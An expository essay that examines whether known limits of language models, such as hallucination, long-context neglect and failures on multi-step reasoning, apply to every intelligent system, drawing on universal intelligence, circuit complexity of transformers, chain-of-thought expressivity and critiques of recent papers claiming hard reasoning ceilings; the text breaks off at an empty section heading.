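# Whether limits found in today's AI systems apply to every intelligent system

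## What it means for a limit to apply to every intelligent system

Neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and most other current AI systems, have limits that researchers have proved mathematically or measured in experiments. Language models state falsehoods as if they were true, overlook material in long documents and make mistakes on problems with many steps. Some of these limits may come from the way engineers build today's networks, in which case a different design would not have them. Others may come from a shortage of time, memory or data, which people and animals face too, and a few may apply to anything that computes or learns. Telling these apart requires checking what the argument for each limit assumes about the system.

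Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that five failings of large language models persist however large the models grow. These are hallucination (false statements presented as true), poor use of long inputs, weak reasoning, unreliable use of documents fetched from a database, and a poor fit between what a model sees and what it writes. The supporting arguments rest on very different assumptions. Some of the theorems on hallucination apply to any computer program, neural or not. The proofs about long inputs concern particular components of one network design. There is no theorem on reasoning, only the argument that training rewards likely text whether or not its inferences are valid. Mohsin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the shortfall on long inputs is "not architectural accident but mathematical necessity", although their own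 table of remedies includes networks that lack the components their proofs concern.

### How a language model works

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The units form layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Before training, engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, which is called the network's architecture. Training then sets the weights. A program compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

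For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, which process all their input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens, weighting some more than others. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model applies no more layers to a hard question than to an easy one before producing the next token. A chain of thought relaxes this constraint because the model writes intermediate text and uses it as input before answering, and each additional token adds another pass through the layers.

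### A definition of intelligence that leaves the mechanism open

A claim about every intelligent system requires some account of what counts as one. The best-known formal proposal, in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starts from the informal idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. The agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but if the coins were biased, a good player would notice after a while and change its guess.

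Combining performance over infinitely many environments into a single number requires giving some environments more weight than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everybody expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers just as well and gives 58. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because there are far more such strings than short programs. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most the fixed length of a translator between them.

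The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here E is the set of all computable environments (those that some program could simulate, given unlimited time and memory) whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the expected total reward of π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so ten extra bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in other environments. A crude agent that only tabulates which actions have brought reward scores higher. AIXI, an ideal agent, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by simplicity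 and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

No program computes K, so nobody can compute these scores or build AIXI. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the breadth of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. That objection matters a great deal for ranking agents but little for limits, because if no agent can earn more than a certain reward in a certain environment, that remains true under any weighting. The definition is useful for studying limits because it applies to an agent whatever its mechanism: π may be a program, a function that no program computes, or a person pressing buttons.

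### How far a limit can reach

The scope of a limit is the set of systems to which the premises of its argument apply. An argument is architecture-independent if none of its premises mentions how the system is built. Scopes come in roughly five sizes.

The narrowest scope a limit can have is a single architecture, or even one component of it. Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so engineers add a signal to each token that marks its position. In the original transformer, this signal consists of sine and cosine waves. Mohsin and colleagues show that, for suitably spread frequencies, the overlap between the signals of two positions shrinks towards zero as the distance between them grows, so the signals provide little positional information about distant tokens. The proof doesn't cover networks that mark positions in another way.

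A limit can also apply to every system with a given budget of time, memory or input, whatever its design. The simplest example is memory. There are fewer than 2^(c+1) programs of at most c bits, while n yes-or-no questions have 2^n possible sets of answers. Once n exceeds c, there is at least one set of answers that none of those programs can produce. This is true for both silicon and neurons, and only more memory can overcome it. Results about networks with a fixed number of layers can also be limits of this kind, to the extent that depth is a budget of consecutive steps.

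Limits on every computable system apply more broadly still. The standard example is the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Whether this limit applies to brains depends on whether a program could in principle reproduce what a brain does. Most researchers on the subject assume that one could, though this is still an assumption. Legg and Hutter saw no evidence that a computer could not simulate the physical universe, at least in the sense of computing its probabilities.

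Other limits apply to any system that learns from finite data. If a coin toss has settled the answer to a question and the learner has never come across the result, its chance of being right is one half, however clever it is. Mohsin and colleagues state a minimum number of examples that a learner needs for m such facts, but their printed proof derives a number that would be enough, not a minimum. The No Free Lunch theorems, which concern learners without prior assumptions, are the best-known related results. Legg and Hutter illustrate the limit with a game. A man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for every yes and loses it for every no. After twelve rounds any sensible player says yes. In the thirteenth round the man shoots whoever says yes, and only a player not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might survive. AIXI could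 fall into the same trap. It is not computable, so a theorem about computable systems does not apply to it, but it still has only its own history to learn from. The sets of systems that these limits cover therefore overlap but are not neatly nested.

Finally, some limits apply to any system that is part of the world it reasons about. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment only exchange signals. The agent takes up no room in the environment, and nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite it. Every real system, including the brain, lacks this separation from its environment. The definition of universal intelligence therefore leaves these limits out, which is one reason to be careful about treating AIXI as a model of perfect intelligence.

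### Three distinctions

Expressivity is what a system could compute with the best possible settings, whether or not training would ever find them. Learnability is what a realistic amount of training can bring it to compute. The two can differ for long inputs. Mohsin and colleagues report that in SlimPajama, a large collection of web text, with inputs of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20 percent of the training pairs involve distances in the upper half of that range, and fewer than 5 percent involve the extreme end. Connections that are seldom used in training hardly change from their random starting values. They also cite a finding that a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a nominal window of 128,000 tokens, used only about 64,000 effectively. These findings don't show that the architecture could not use the rest. Different data or a different training method may remove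 a limit on learnability, but no training can remove a limit on expressivity.

The order of "every" and "some" is easier to overlook. "For every system there is a problem it fails" is a much weaker claim than "there is a problem every system fails", just as every whole number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others. The first theorem of Mohsin and colleagues is of the weaker kind. Suppose a program lists language models without end, as model 0, model 1 and so on, and lists all possible questions likewise. Suppose also that the right answer to question 7 is defined as something other than what model 7 outputs, and likewise for every other number. Each model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. But a program can answer every question correctly by running the model with the same number and outputting something else. That program just isn't on the list. The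 paper concludes from this theorem that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible, which goes further than the proof. The halting problem does give a limit of the stronger kind, because its questions and right answers stay fixed and every computable system gets infinitely many of them wrong.

Errors can be rare even if there are infinitely many of them. There are infinitely many square numbers, yet they make up a tenth of the first hundred whole numbers and only a thousandth of the first million. A proof that failures exist, or that they never run out, concerns the worst case and does not show how often a user will typically meet them. Mohsin and colleagues strengthen their theorem from one failure per model to infinitely many, and on that basis describe hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional". Their printed construction contains an error. It selects the model to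 defeat at question k as k mod (k+1), which always equals k, so each model again fails only once. Returning to every model on the list again and again fixes this, and the theorem is true, but showing that hallucination is pervasive would require evidence about the questions people actually ask.

### Swapping the system

A fairly mechanical way to find the scope of a limit is to write out the premises of the argument for it, replace the network with a different system, and see which premises fail. Good substitutes are a brain, a looped network (one that can run the same layers as many times as a problem requires), and an ideal reasoner such as AIXI.

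Take a small result about attention. In a standard transformer, attention gives each token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by a formula called softmax. If the relevant token has score s and the others have scores x₁, x₂ and so on, the relevant token receives

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{x_1} + e^{x_2} + \dots}$$

of the total. Let the relevant token score 5 and all the others 0. Among 1,000 tokens it receives about 13 percent of the attention, and among 100,000 only about 0.15 percent. To keep half the attention its score would have to rise with the logarithm of the input's length, to 6.9 in the shorter input and 11.5 in the longer. Mohsin and colleagues prove the general version: if the relevant score stays put while irrelevant tokens accumulate, the share falls to zero.

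The proof has three premises: attention uses softmax over all the tokens, the irrelevant scores are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the relevant score does not grow with the input. AIXI has no attention mechanism, so the first premise is false for it. That premise is also false for brains, unless neuroscientists find that they divide attention by the same formula. A looped network may well use softmax, and then the limit applies to each pass over the tokens. But the proof covers only a single pass, and an early pass might discard most of the irrelevant material. Even an ordinary transformer can avoid the limit if training raises the relevant score or engineers restrict attention to the few highest-scoring tokens. The limit therefore applies to softmax attention under these conditions, and is not mathematically necessary for every system that reads long documents.

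If a premise doesn't hold for a system, the argument for a limit no longer applies to that system, but the system may still have the limit. For example, people also miss the one sentence that matters in a long contract. They may do so for reasons unrelated to softmax, but showing this requires evidence about people.

Sometimes only part of a result applies to every intelligent system. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that every text-generation task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much of the uncertainty about the right output the available context can resolve. This limit applies to any system: a railway clerk who is asked when the train leaves, but not told which train, can do no better than a language model. Majumdar adds that autoregressive generation, in which a model produces text one token after another,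 lowers the ceiling further. That part of the argument does not cover a system that drafts a whole answer and then revises it.

### One intelligence or many

Researchers who agree on every theorem may still disagree about what to expect from systems that no theorem covers. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces much of this disagreement to two views that researchers seldom state. Realists hold that a single process underlies intelligence in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that one can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Universal intelligence and AIXI are realist ideas. Pluralists deny all three claims. They hold that there are many intelligences with no common core, and that each can be understood only in the setting that shaped it.

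Pluralists and realists disagree about what desert ants show. The ants live on nearly featureless ground and find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This method would do badly in a forest, which has many obstacles and landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people approximate solutions to the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, and differ only in the implementation. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description that human observers impose, and that the ant and the person face different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings. Octopuses raise a similar difficulty, since much of their neural processing takes place in their arms and it is unclear where to look for the single process.

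On the realist view, a limit on the universal process itself would hold in every intelligent system, while the particular shortcomings of one system are faults in its implementation. Oldenburg and colleagues find that realists treat failures as missing components that engineering or more training can supply. A realist also has reason to take notice when networks and people fail at the same task, because the failure may come from the process they share. Pluralists read a model's systematic failures as signs of a qualitative difference from human thought that more scale will not remove. They would expect a limit in a language model to imply little about brains, and would suspect that any resemblance between the two comes from the test.

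A proof covers the same systems under either view. If an octopus is computable, the halting problem applies to it, whether or not it shares an algorithm with any other intelligent system. The choice of view matters when the evidence consists of measurements and someone has to decide how far to generalise from them. Pluralism can also make the phrase "every intelligent system" uninformative. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every cognitive strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. A claim about all systems with a certain memory, or all systems that learn from finite data, does not have this problem.

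Many researchers hold views between the two. A researcher can believe in a single underlying process and still test abilities one by one, because no usable universal measure exists. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell leans towards pluralism. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, but she also proposes to study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. A strict pluralist would have to ask what the same test could measure in such different minds.

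Generalising from people is also risky, because human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. To manage this risk, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, proposes a criterion of necessity in the preprint *What General Intelligence Requires*. A property counts as a requirement only if a system without it could not acquire competence across some substantial class of tasks. The criterion is sensible, but a single example cannot show that a property meets it. A theorem can show this if its premises are weak enough, and a working system that succeeds without the property would show that it is not a requirement.

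## Limits of a network with a fixed number of layers

Most proofs that transformers are limited in multi-step reasoning start from their fixed number of layers. A model with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of computation to produce each token, even if the answer is the outcome of a thousand consecutive steps. The proofs compare transformers with Boolean circuits, an older model of parallel computation in which the number of rounds is precisely defined.

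### From layers to circuits

A Boolean circuit consists of gates that compute simple functions of ones and zeros. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate, a kind of threshold gate, outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level work at the same time, so depth measures running time on a machine with as many processors as it needs.

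Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a separate circuit for every input length n, all generated by one simple rule. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these four gates can solve if their depth is the same for every n and their size grows no faster than some power of n. Removing majority gates gives AC⁰, a provably smaller class.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that one pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰. The proofs replace each part of the transformer with a piece of circuit and add up the depth. If the network calculates with numbers of c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c, each number has only about n^c possible values. A circuit can therefore contain a complete lookup table for any operation on one or two of these numbers, with one gate to recognise each entry and a further level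 to read out the answer. Multiplication, the exponentials in softmax and the simple functions between attention steps can all be computed with such tables.

Attention also adds up contributions from all n tokens, and a table for n numbers would be far too large. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this addition either, because they cannot even determine whether most of their inputs are 1. Circuits with majority gates can. To count the ones among n bits, such a circuit tests in parallel whether there are at least one, at least two and so on up to n, and the highest count that passes is the total. Counting the ones in every binary column this way and combining the totals takes a few more levels, and the number of levels still does not depend on n. One transformer layer therefore becomes a circuit of some constant depth k, and L layers become a circuit of depth kL, which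 grows wider with longer inputs but no deeper.

The proof requires the number of layers and attention heads to stay fixed, the network's width to grow at most polynomially, and its precision to grow only as the logarithm of n. Logarithmic precision is a fairly natural choice, because 10 bits are enough to number about 1,000 positions and 20 bits a million. If the number of bits stays fixed, the network cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input, since the share 1/n eventually rounds to zero, and the class shrinks to AC⁰. With unlimited precision the argument fails, because a single number could then hold an entire input, but no real machine has unlimited precision. The bound is also close to tight, because transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their width may grow polynomially.

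These results describe what happens as the input length n grows. For inputs up to any fixed length, a large enough constant-depth circuit can solve any problem, if only by looking up the answer. The theorem therefore doesn't give a length at which a 32-layer model must start failing.

### Five cups in a row

If five cups stand in a row and somebody makes n swaps, each between two cups, a person can find the final order by keeping track of the current order and updating it after each swap. A parallel machine can finish in fewer successive steps because it can combine swaps before computing the order they act on.

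Five cups in a row, A B C D E, go through four swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. One processor combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement that moves the cup at position 1 to 3, the cup at 2 to 1, and the cup at 3 to 2. At the same time, a second processor combines the last two swaps into one that moves the cup at 3 to 5, the cup at 4 to 3, and the cup at 5 to 4. Joining the two results moves A from 1 to 3 to 5 and every other cup one place to the left, so the final order is B C D E A. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left to combine, so a thousand swaps take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20.

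The number of rounds grows slowly, while a transformer's number of layers stays fixed. In the 1980s the mathematician David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. If some constant-depth threshold circuit could compute where five cups end up after any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. Constant depth is enough for four cups, because rearrangements of four objects break down into simpler counting problems.

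Other problems believed to be out of reach include evaluating deeply nested true-or-false formulas and simulating an arbitrary finite automaton, a machine that reads its input symbol by symbol and has a fixed number of internal states. Testing whether a path of one-way links leads from one point of a graph to another is harder still, and solving systems of linear equations is even harder. Each of these results depends on an unproved separation between classes. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that researchers do not even know whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In this field, the claim that a transformer "cannot" solve such a problem means that it cannot unless a widely held conjecture is false.

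The premises concern rounds of parallel computation and limited precision, and attention matters only because threshold circuits can simulate it. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) concludes more broadly that any architecture parallel enough for training at massive scale will probably obey similar restrictions, which is a plausible engineering argument but not a theorem. A looped network falls outside the bound because it can repeat its layers log n times and track the cups. The bound also doesn't cover a brain as long as activity can keep circulating through it, although a person making a judgement in a fraction of a second has time for only a limited number of consecutive steps. The limit thus depends on the number of rounds available, which today's transformers fix in advance for each token.

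### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought gives the model more rounds. In the cup problem, the model can write down the order after each swap. A few layers can compute each new order from the previous one and the next swap, so n swaps take a number of tokens proportional to n.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned this observation into general bounds. Let TIME(r) be the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape, solves in about r steps. Let CoT(r) be the set that some transformer solves with about r intermediate tokens. For r at least as large as n,

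$$\mathrm{TIME}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(r^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors do not count.

The proof of the first inclusion builds a transformer that simulates the Turing machine with one token per step. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it has just written and the direction the head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head. It adds up the moves to find the current position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and copies the symbol written then.

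Matching positions is difficult because attention computes averages, so a position x appears at token i as x/i, and the denominator differs from token to token. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the denominator with layer normalisation, a standard transformer operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. They apply it to the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), and i cancels out. The inner product of two vectors normalised this way is exactly 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise. It is 0.997 for positions 3 and 4, but for positions 300 and 301 it differs from 1 by less than one part in ten billion. The construction therefore needs more precision as the chain grows.

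The second inclusion holds because each new token attends to all earlier ones, so a Turing machine needs roughly r² steps to simulate the generation of r tokens.

How much power a transformer gains depends on how the length of the chain grows with the input:

- A logarithmic number of steps adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such transformers stay within the class L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory. A counting argument gives the tighter bound TC⁰, which Kolaitis and Sengupta report. With two possible tokens, a chain of 20 tokens has about a million possible versions, and in general a chain of logarithmic length has only polynomially many. A circuit can check all of them simultaneously and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have produced.
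- With linearly many steps, a transformer can simulate every finite automaton and so follow the cups. It still solves nothing that requires much more than n² time or more memory than some multiple of n.
- With quadratically many steps, it can run a standard algorithm that tests whether one point of a directed graph is reachable from another.
- With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

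These constructions use a slightly generalised normalisation and an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought can be as long as needed. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running polynomially many passes through a large model is probably impractical.

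The two inclusions leave a gap between r and r². They are enough to show that a transformer can solve more problems with r^2.01 steps than with r, but not that it can solve more with n^1.5 steps than with n. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that CoT(r) is strictly smaller than CoT(r^(1+ε)) for every ε above zero, provided r is at least n and grows regularly. For example, some problems are solvable with n^1.01 steps but not with n.

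Their proof closes the gap by padding inputs with dummy symbols. Suppose, for contradiction, that r^(1+ε) steps solved nothing more than r steps do. Take any problem that needs r^(1+2ε) steps and lengthen its inputs with dummies. Measured against the longer input, the same number of steps is only about r^(1+ε), so by assumption about r steps would be enough for the padded problem. A transformer can write the dummies at the start of its chain of thought and then solve the padded version, using at most r^(1+ε) steps in total. By the same assumption, r^(1+2ε) steps would then also solve nothing more than r steps do. Each repetition of the argument doubles the excess in the exponent. Starting from ε = 0.01, ten repetitions bring the exponent above 9, which contradicts older bounds proving that the extra steps help in that range. Most of the paper shows that a transformer can carry out the padding,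 for instance by ignoring the dummies while it works on the original problem.

No chain length is therefore enough to solve every problem, although the proof doesn't identify a practical problem that needs the extra steps. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 is a similar result for ordinary computers. Once a transformer can write a chain of any length, its expressive limits look much like those of any machine with a limited running time.

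### What training can find

These results all concern expressivity, and training may never produce the simulations they describe. Training examples have a maximum length, so a useful chain of thought has to generalise to longer problems. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) uses an idealised model of learning to study when it does. The learner sees every correct partial chain up to length n and selects a transformer that fits them all, preferring simple solutions that treat all positions alike. It succeeds if, from some n onwards, the selected transformer also continues much longer chains correctly.

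In this framework, transformers generalise to longer inputs on the tasks that a program in C-RASP can perform. C-RASP is a small programming language whose basic operations count and compare tokens. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can generate the whole chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, from a fixed finite vocabulary, then the problem lies in TC⁰. For problems outside TC⁰, there are infinitely many training lengths at which the learner will fail on sufficiently longer inputs. A chain of thought lets transformers express solutions to problems outside TC⁰, but under these conditions they do not reliably learn solutions that extend to longer inputs.

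Two operations in the simulation of a Turing machine cause the trouble. One is going to an arbitrary position and copying what is there, and the other is finding the latest of several entries for the same position. For the first, Kraus and colleagues give every position its own label, a "signpost" token, so that the model can match labels instead of calculating positions. For the second, they have the chain record changes of value, not just values. If a cell has changed from 0 to 1, back to 0 and to 1 again, the log contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. The extra change to 1 shows that the cell now contains 1, so the model doesn't have to work out which entry came last. They prove that, with both remedies and an unlimited supply of signposts, transformers can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length, with a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's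 running time. A real model has a finite vocabulary, but its input window is also finite, and a window of N tokens needs only about N/2 signposts.

To test these ideas, Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers of 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30 and evaluated them up to length 60. One task was parity, deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. The models failed on longer strings with an ordinary chain of thought, but were reliable up to twice the training length with the value-change format. In the five-object rearrangement task, signposts extended reliable performance to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the value-change format improved it further. Signposts also helped with true-or-false formulas. These results come from the three best runs for each format, chosen partly by their performance on longer problems, so they show that such generalisation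 is possible, but not how often training produces it. Signposts in the prompt also generally improved the answers of three existing language models, of 7, 24 and 70 billion parameters, with larger gains on longer problems.

Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, belongs to TC⁰, and a transformer can compute it in principle. Yet models trained on an ordinary chain of thought fail on strings longer than those they were trained on. Failure on long problems is therefore weak evidence that the architecture cannot solve them.

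### Walls in the experiments

Experimenters have nevertheless often interpreted such failures as fundamental limits. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles about neighbours with different houses and pets, and an optimisation problem as graphs of elementary steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time and almost never succeeded with larger numbers. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3 on a large set of multiplications made it nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but not on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of computations from their training data and had not learned a general procedure.

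The circuit bound doesn't explain this, because multiplying two whole numbers is in TC⁰ and adding them is even in AC⁰. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things that constant-depth transformers cannot compute, but this does not follow from the bound it cites. The paper also treats low benchmark scores as a sign of intrinsic difficulty. One of its examples is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best model it lists, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 29.2 percent. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Such models write long chains of thought, so the newer score doesn't contradict any theorem about a single pass, but it does show that a low score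 is weak evidence that a task is fundamentally impossible.

The best-known claim of a hard limit comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used puzzles of adjustable size to test models trained to write long chains of thought. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To transfer n disks, the player moves the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves satisfies M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 with M(1) = 1, which gives 2^n − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy had collapsed by about ten disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote shorter chains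 of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test required models to print every move, so a model could know the method and still run out of space. Models did well even with fifteen disks when asked for a program that prints the moves. The objection is right about the largest towers. At roughly ten tokens per move, fifteen disks take over 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But ten disks take only about 10,000, so lack of space doesn't explain the failures there. Shojaee and colleagues had also included the solution algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

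That experiment shows that the problem is carrying out the method, not finding it, and occasional slips are enough to cause a collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 99.5 percent, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It would complete seven disks 53 percent of the time, eight disks 28 percent and ten disks less than 1 percent. A person with the same error rate would do no better. Depth is not the obstacle, because anyone can work out a single move directly from its number. The smallest disk makes every odd-numbered move, the second disk makes moves 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the third makes moves 4, 12, 20 and so on.

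A language model can solve very long puzzles when its occasional errors are caught along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reports an error-free solution to the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave a small OpenAI model the strategy and asked it for one move at a time from the current position. They repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. The system around the model kept track of the disks, so the model was not reasoning unaided, but the result shows that it could perform the individual steps.

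### A ceiling set by architecture?

Claims of a wall have continued in 2026. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, reports that three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5) fail on rearrangement puzzles that a simple search program solves in under a tenth of a second. The thesis offers a general explanation, "an accuracy ceiling set by architecture alone". Beyond a critical number of reasoning steps, accuracy supposedly falls off steeply, and no amount of training moves that point outwards. Guo measured it in twelve models, from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, using addition, proof checking and navigation on a grid. The results lay between 19 and 30 steps and roughly followed the formula

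$$d^* \approx 2.74 \,\ln L \,\sqrt{\ln d},$$

where L is the number of layers and d the width. For 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this gives 27.4 steps.

The theoretical argument depends mainly on the capacity of the residual stream, the list of d numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer for each token. Guo reasons that m steps with s possible outcomes each require m·log s bits, so a long enough chain must exceed this capacity. But a reasoner rarely needs its whole history. Tracking five cups through any number of swaps requires only their current order, which is one of 120 and takes less than 7 bits. If a task does require the history, the chain of thought contains it, and attention can read it back. The figures don't support the argument either. At 10 bits per number, a width of 4,096 provides about 41,000 bits, enough to record the order after each of nearly 6,000 swaps.

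The printed derivation reaches a much smaller limit because it mistakenly drops a factor of d. It divides a capacity of d·log n bits by log d bits per step and obtains log n. The units of reasoning depth are also inconsistent. The thesis defines depth as the number of intermediate tokens times the number of layers, but the experiments count digits, proof steps and moves on the grid. By the thesis's definition, a single token from a 32-layer model already has a depth of 32, which exceeds that model's supposed limit of about 27.

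Guo also assumes that nothing corrects errors and that each step enlarges the error by an amount proportional to the error's square, with roughly the same coefficient in every layer. The support for this includes measurements of trained models' weights, but training changes weights, and Guo allows fine-tuning with unlimited data to alter any of them as long as the architecture stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and suitable weights can follow a finite automaton through a chain of any length without error. Their transformer differs from a standard one in some details, but the result makes it very doubtful that fixed depth and width alone limit a network to a few dozen steps.

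Guo's fine-tuning experiment does little to test the theoretical bound. Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 worked solutions recovered only 3.2 percentage points of accuracy beyond the limit, but at a depth of 40 the bound allows a recovery of about 68 points, so almost any result would have been consistent with it. The measurements are still interesting as a description of twelve fairly small models. The deeper and wider models did somewhat better, but most were also newer and trained on more data, and comparing the models cannot separate these causes.

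Guo explicitly states that the ceiling does not apply to changed architectures or to systems that use tools or retrieve documents. On 300 software tasks that require tracking changes across several files, Guo reports scores of 24 to 37 percent for unaided reasoning models and 86 to 94 percent for systems with external tools. But a chain of thought is also memory outside the layers, so if the argument exempts external memory, it is unclear why it should apply to models that write down their reasoning.

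## Limits set by the cost of the problem

Loops and chains of thought give a network more rounds of computation, but they don't change how many rounds a task requires. Complexity theorists study how the minimum number of consecutive rounds, or the minimum total work, needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, independently of any particular machine. These limits apply to any system that must solve every case of the problem, whether it is a network, an ordinary computer or a brain.

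### Work that resists sharing

P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length n. NC is the class of problems that polynomially many processors, working in parallel, can solve in a number of rounds that grows no faster than some power of log n. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400. The processors can add a million numbers in about 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. The five-cup problem can be solved in pairs the same way, so it is in NC, and NC therefore probably contains problems that a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve.

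Every problem in NC is also in P, since a single processor can do the work of all the others in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is in NC. Most complexity theorists believe some are not, and the most likely exceptions are the P-complete problems. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given Boolean circuit on given inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates one at a time, each once its inputs are known.

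The circuit value problem is P-complete because any computation in P can be written out as a circuit, with a group of gates for each memory cell at each time step. The wiring is so regular that many processors can lay it out quickly. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give one for every problem in P. Calling a P-complete problem "inherently serial" relies on the unproved conjecture that some problems in P have no fast parallel method.

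Even if the conjecture is true, it allows large speed-ups. A parallel machine that cut n steps to the square root of n, for example from a million to a thousand, would not contradict it, because the square root of n still grows faster than any power of log n.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

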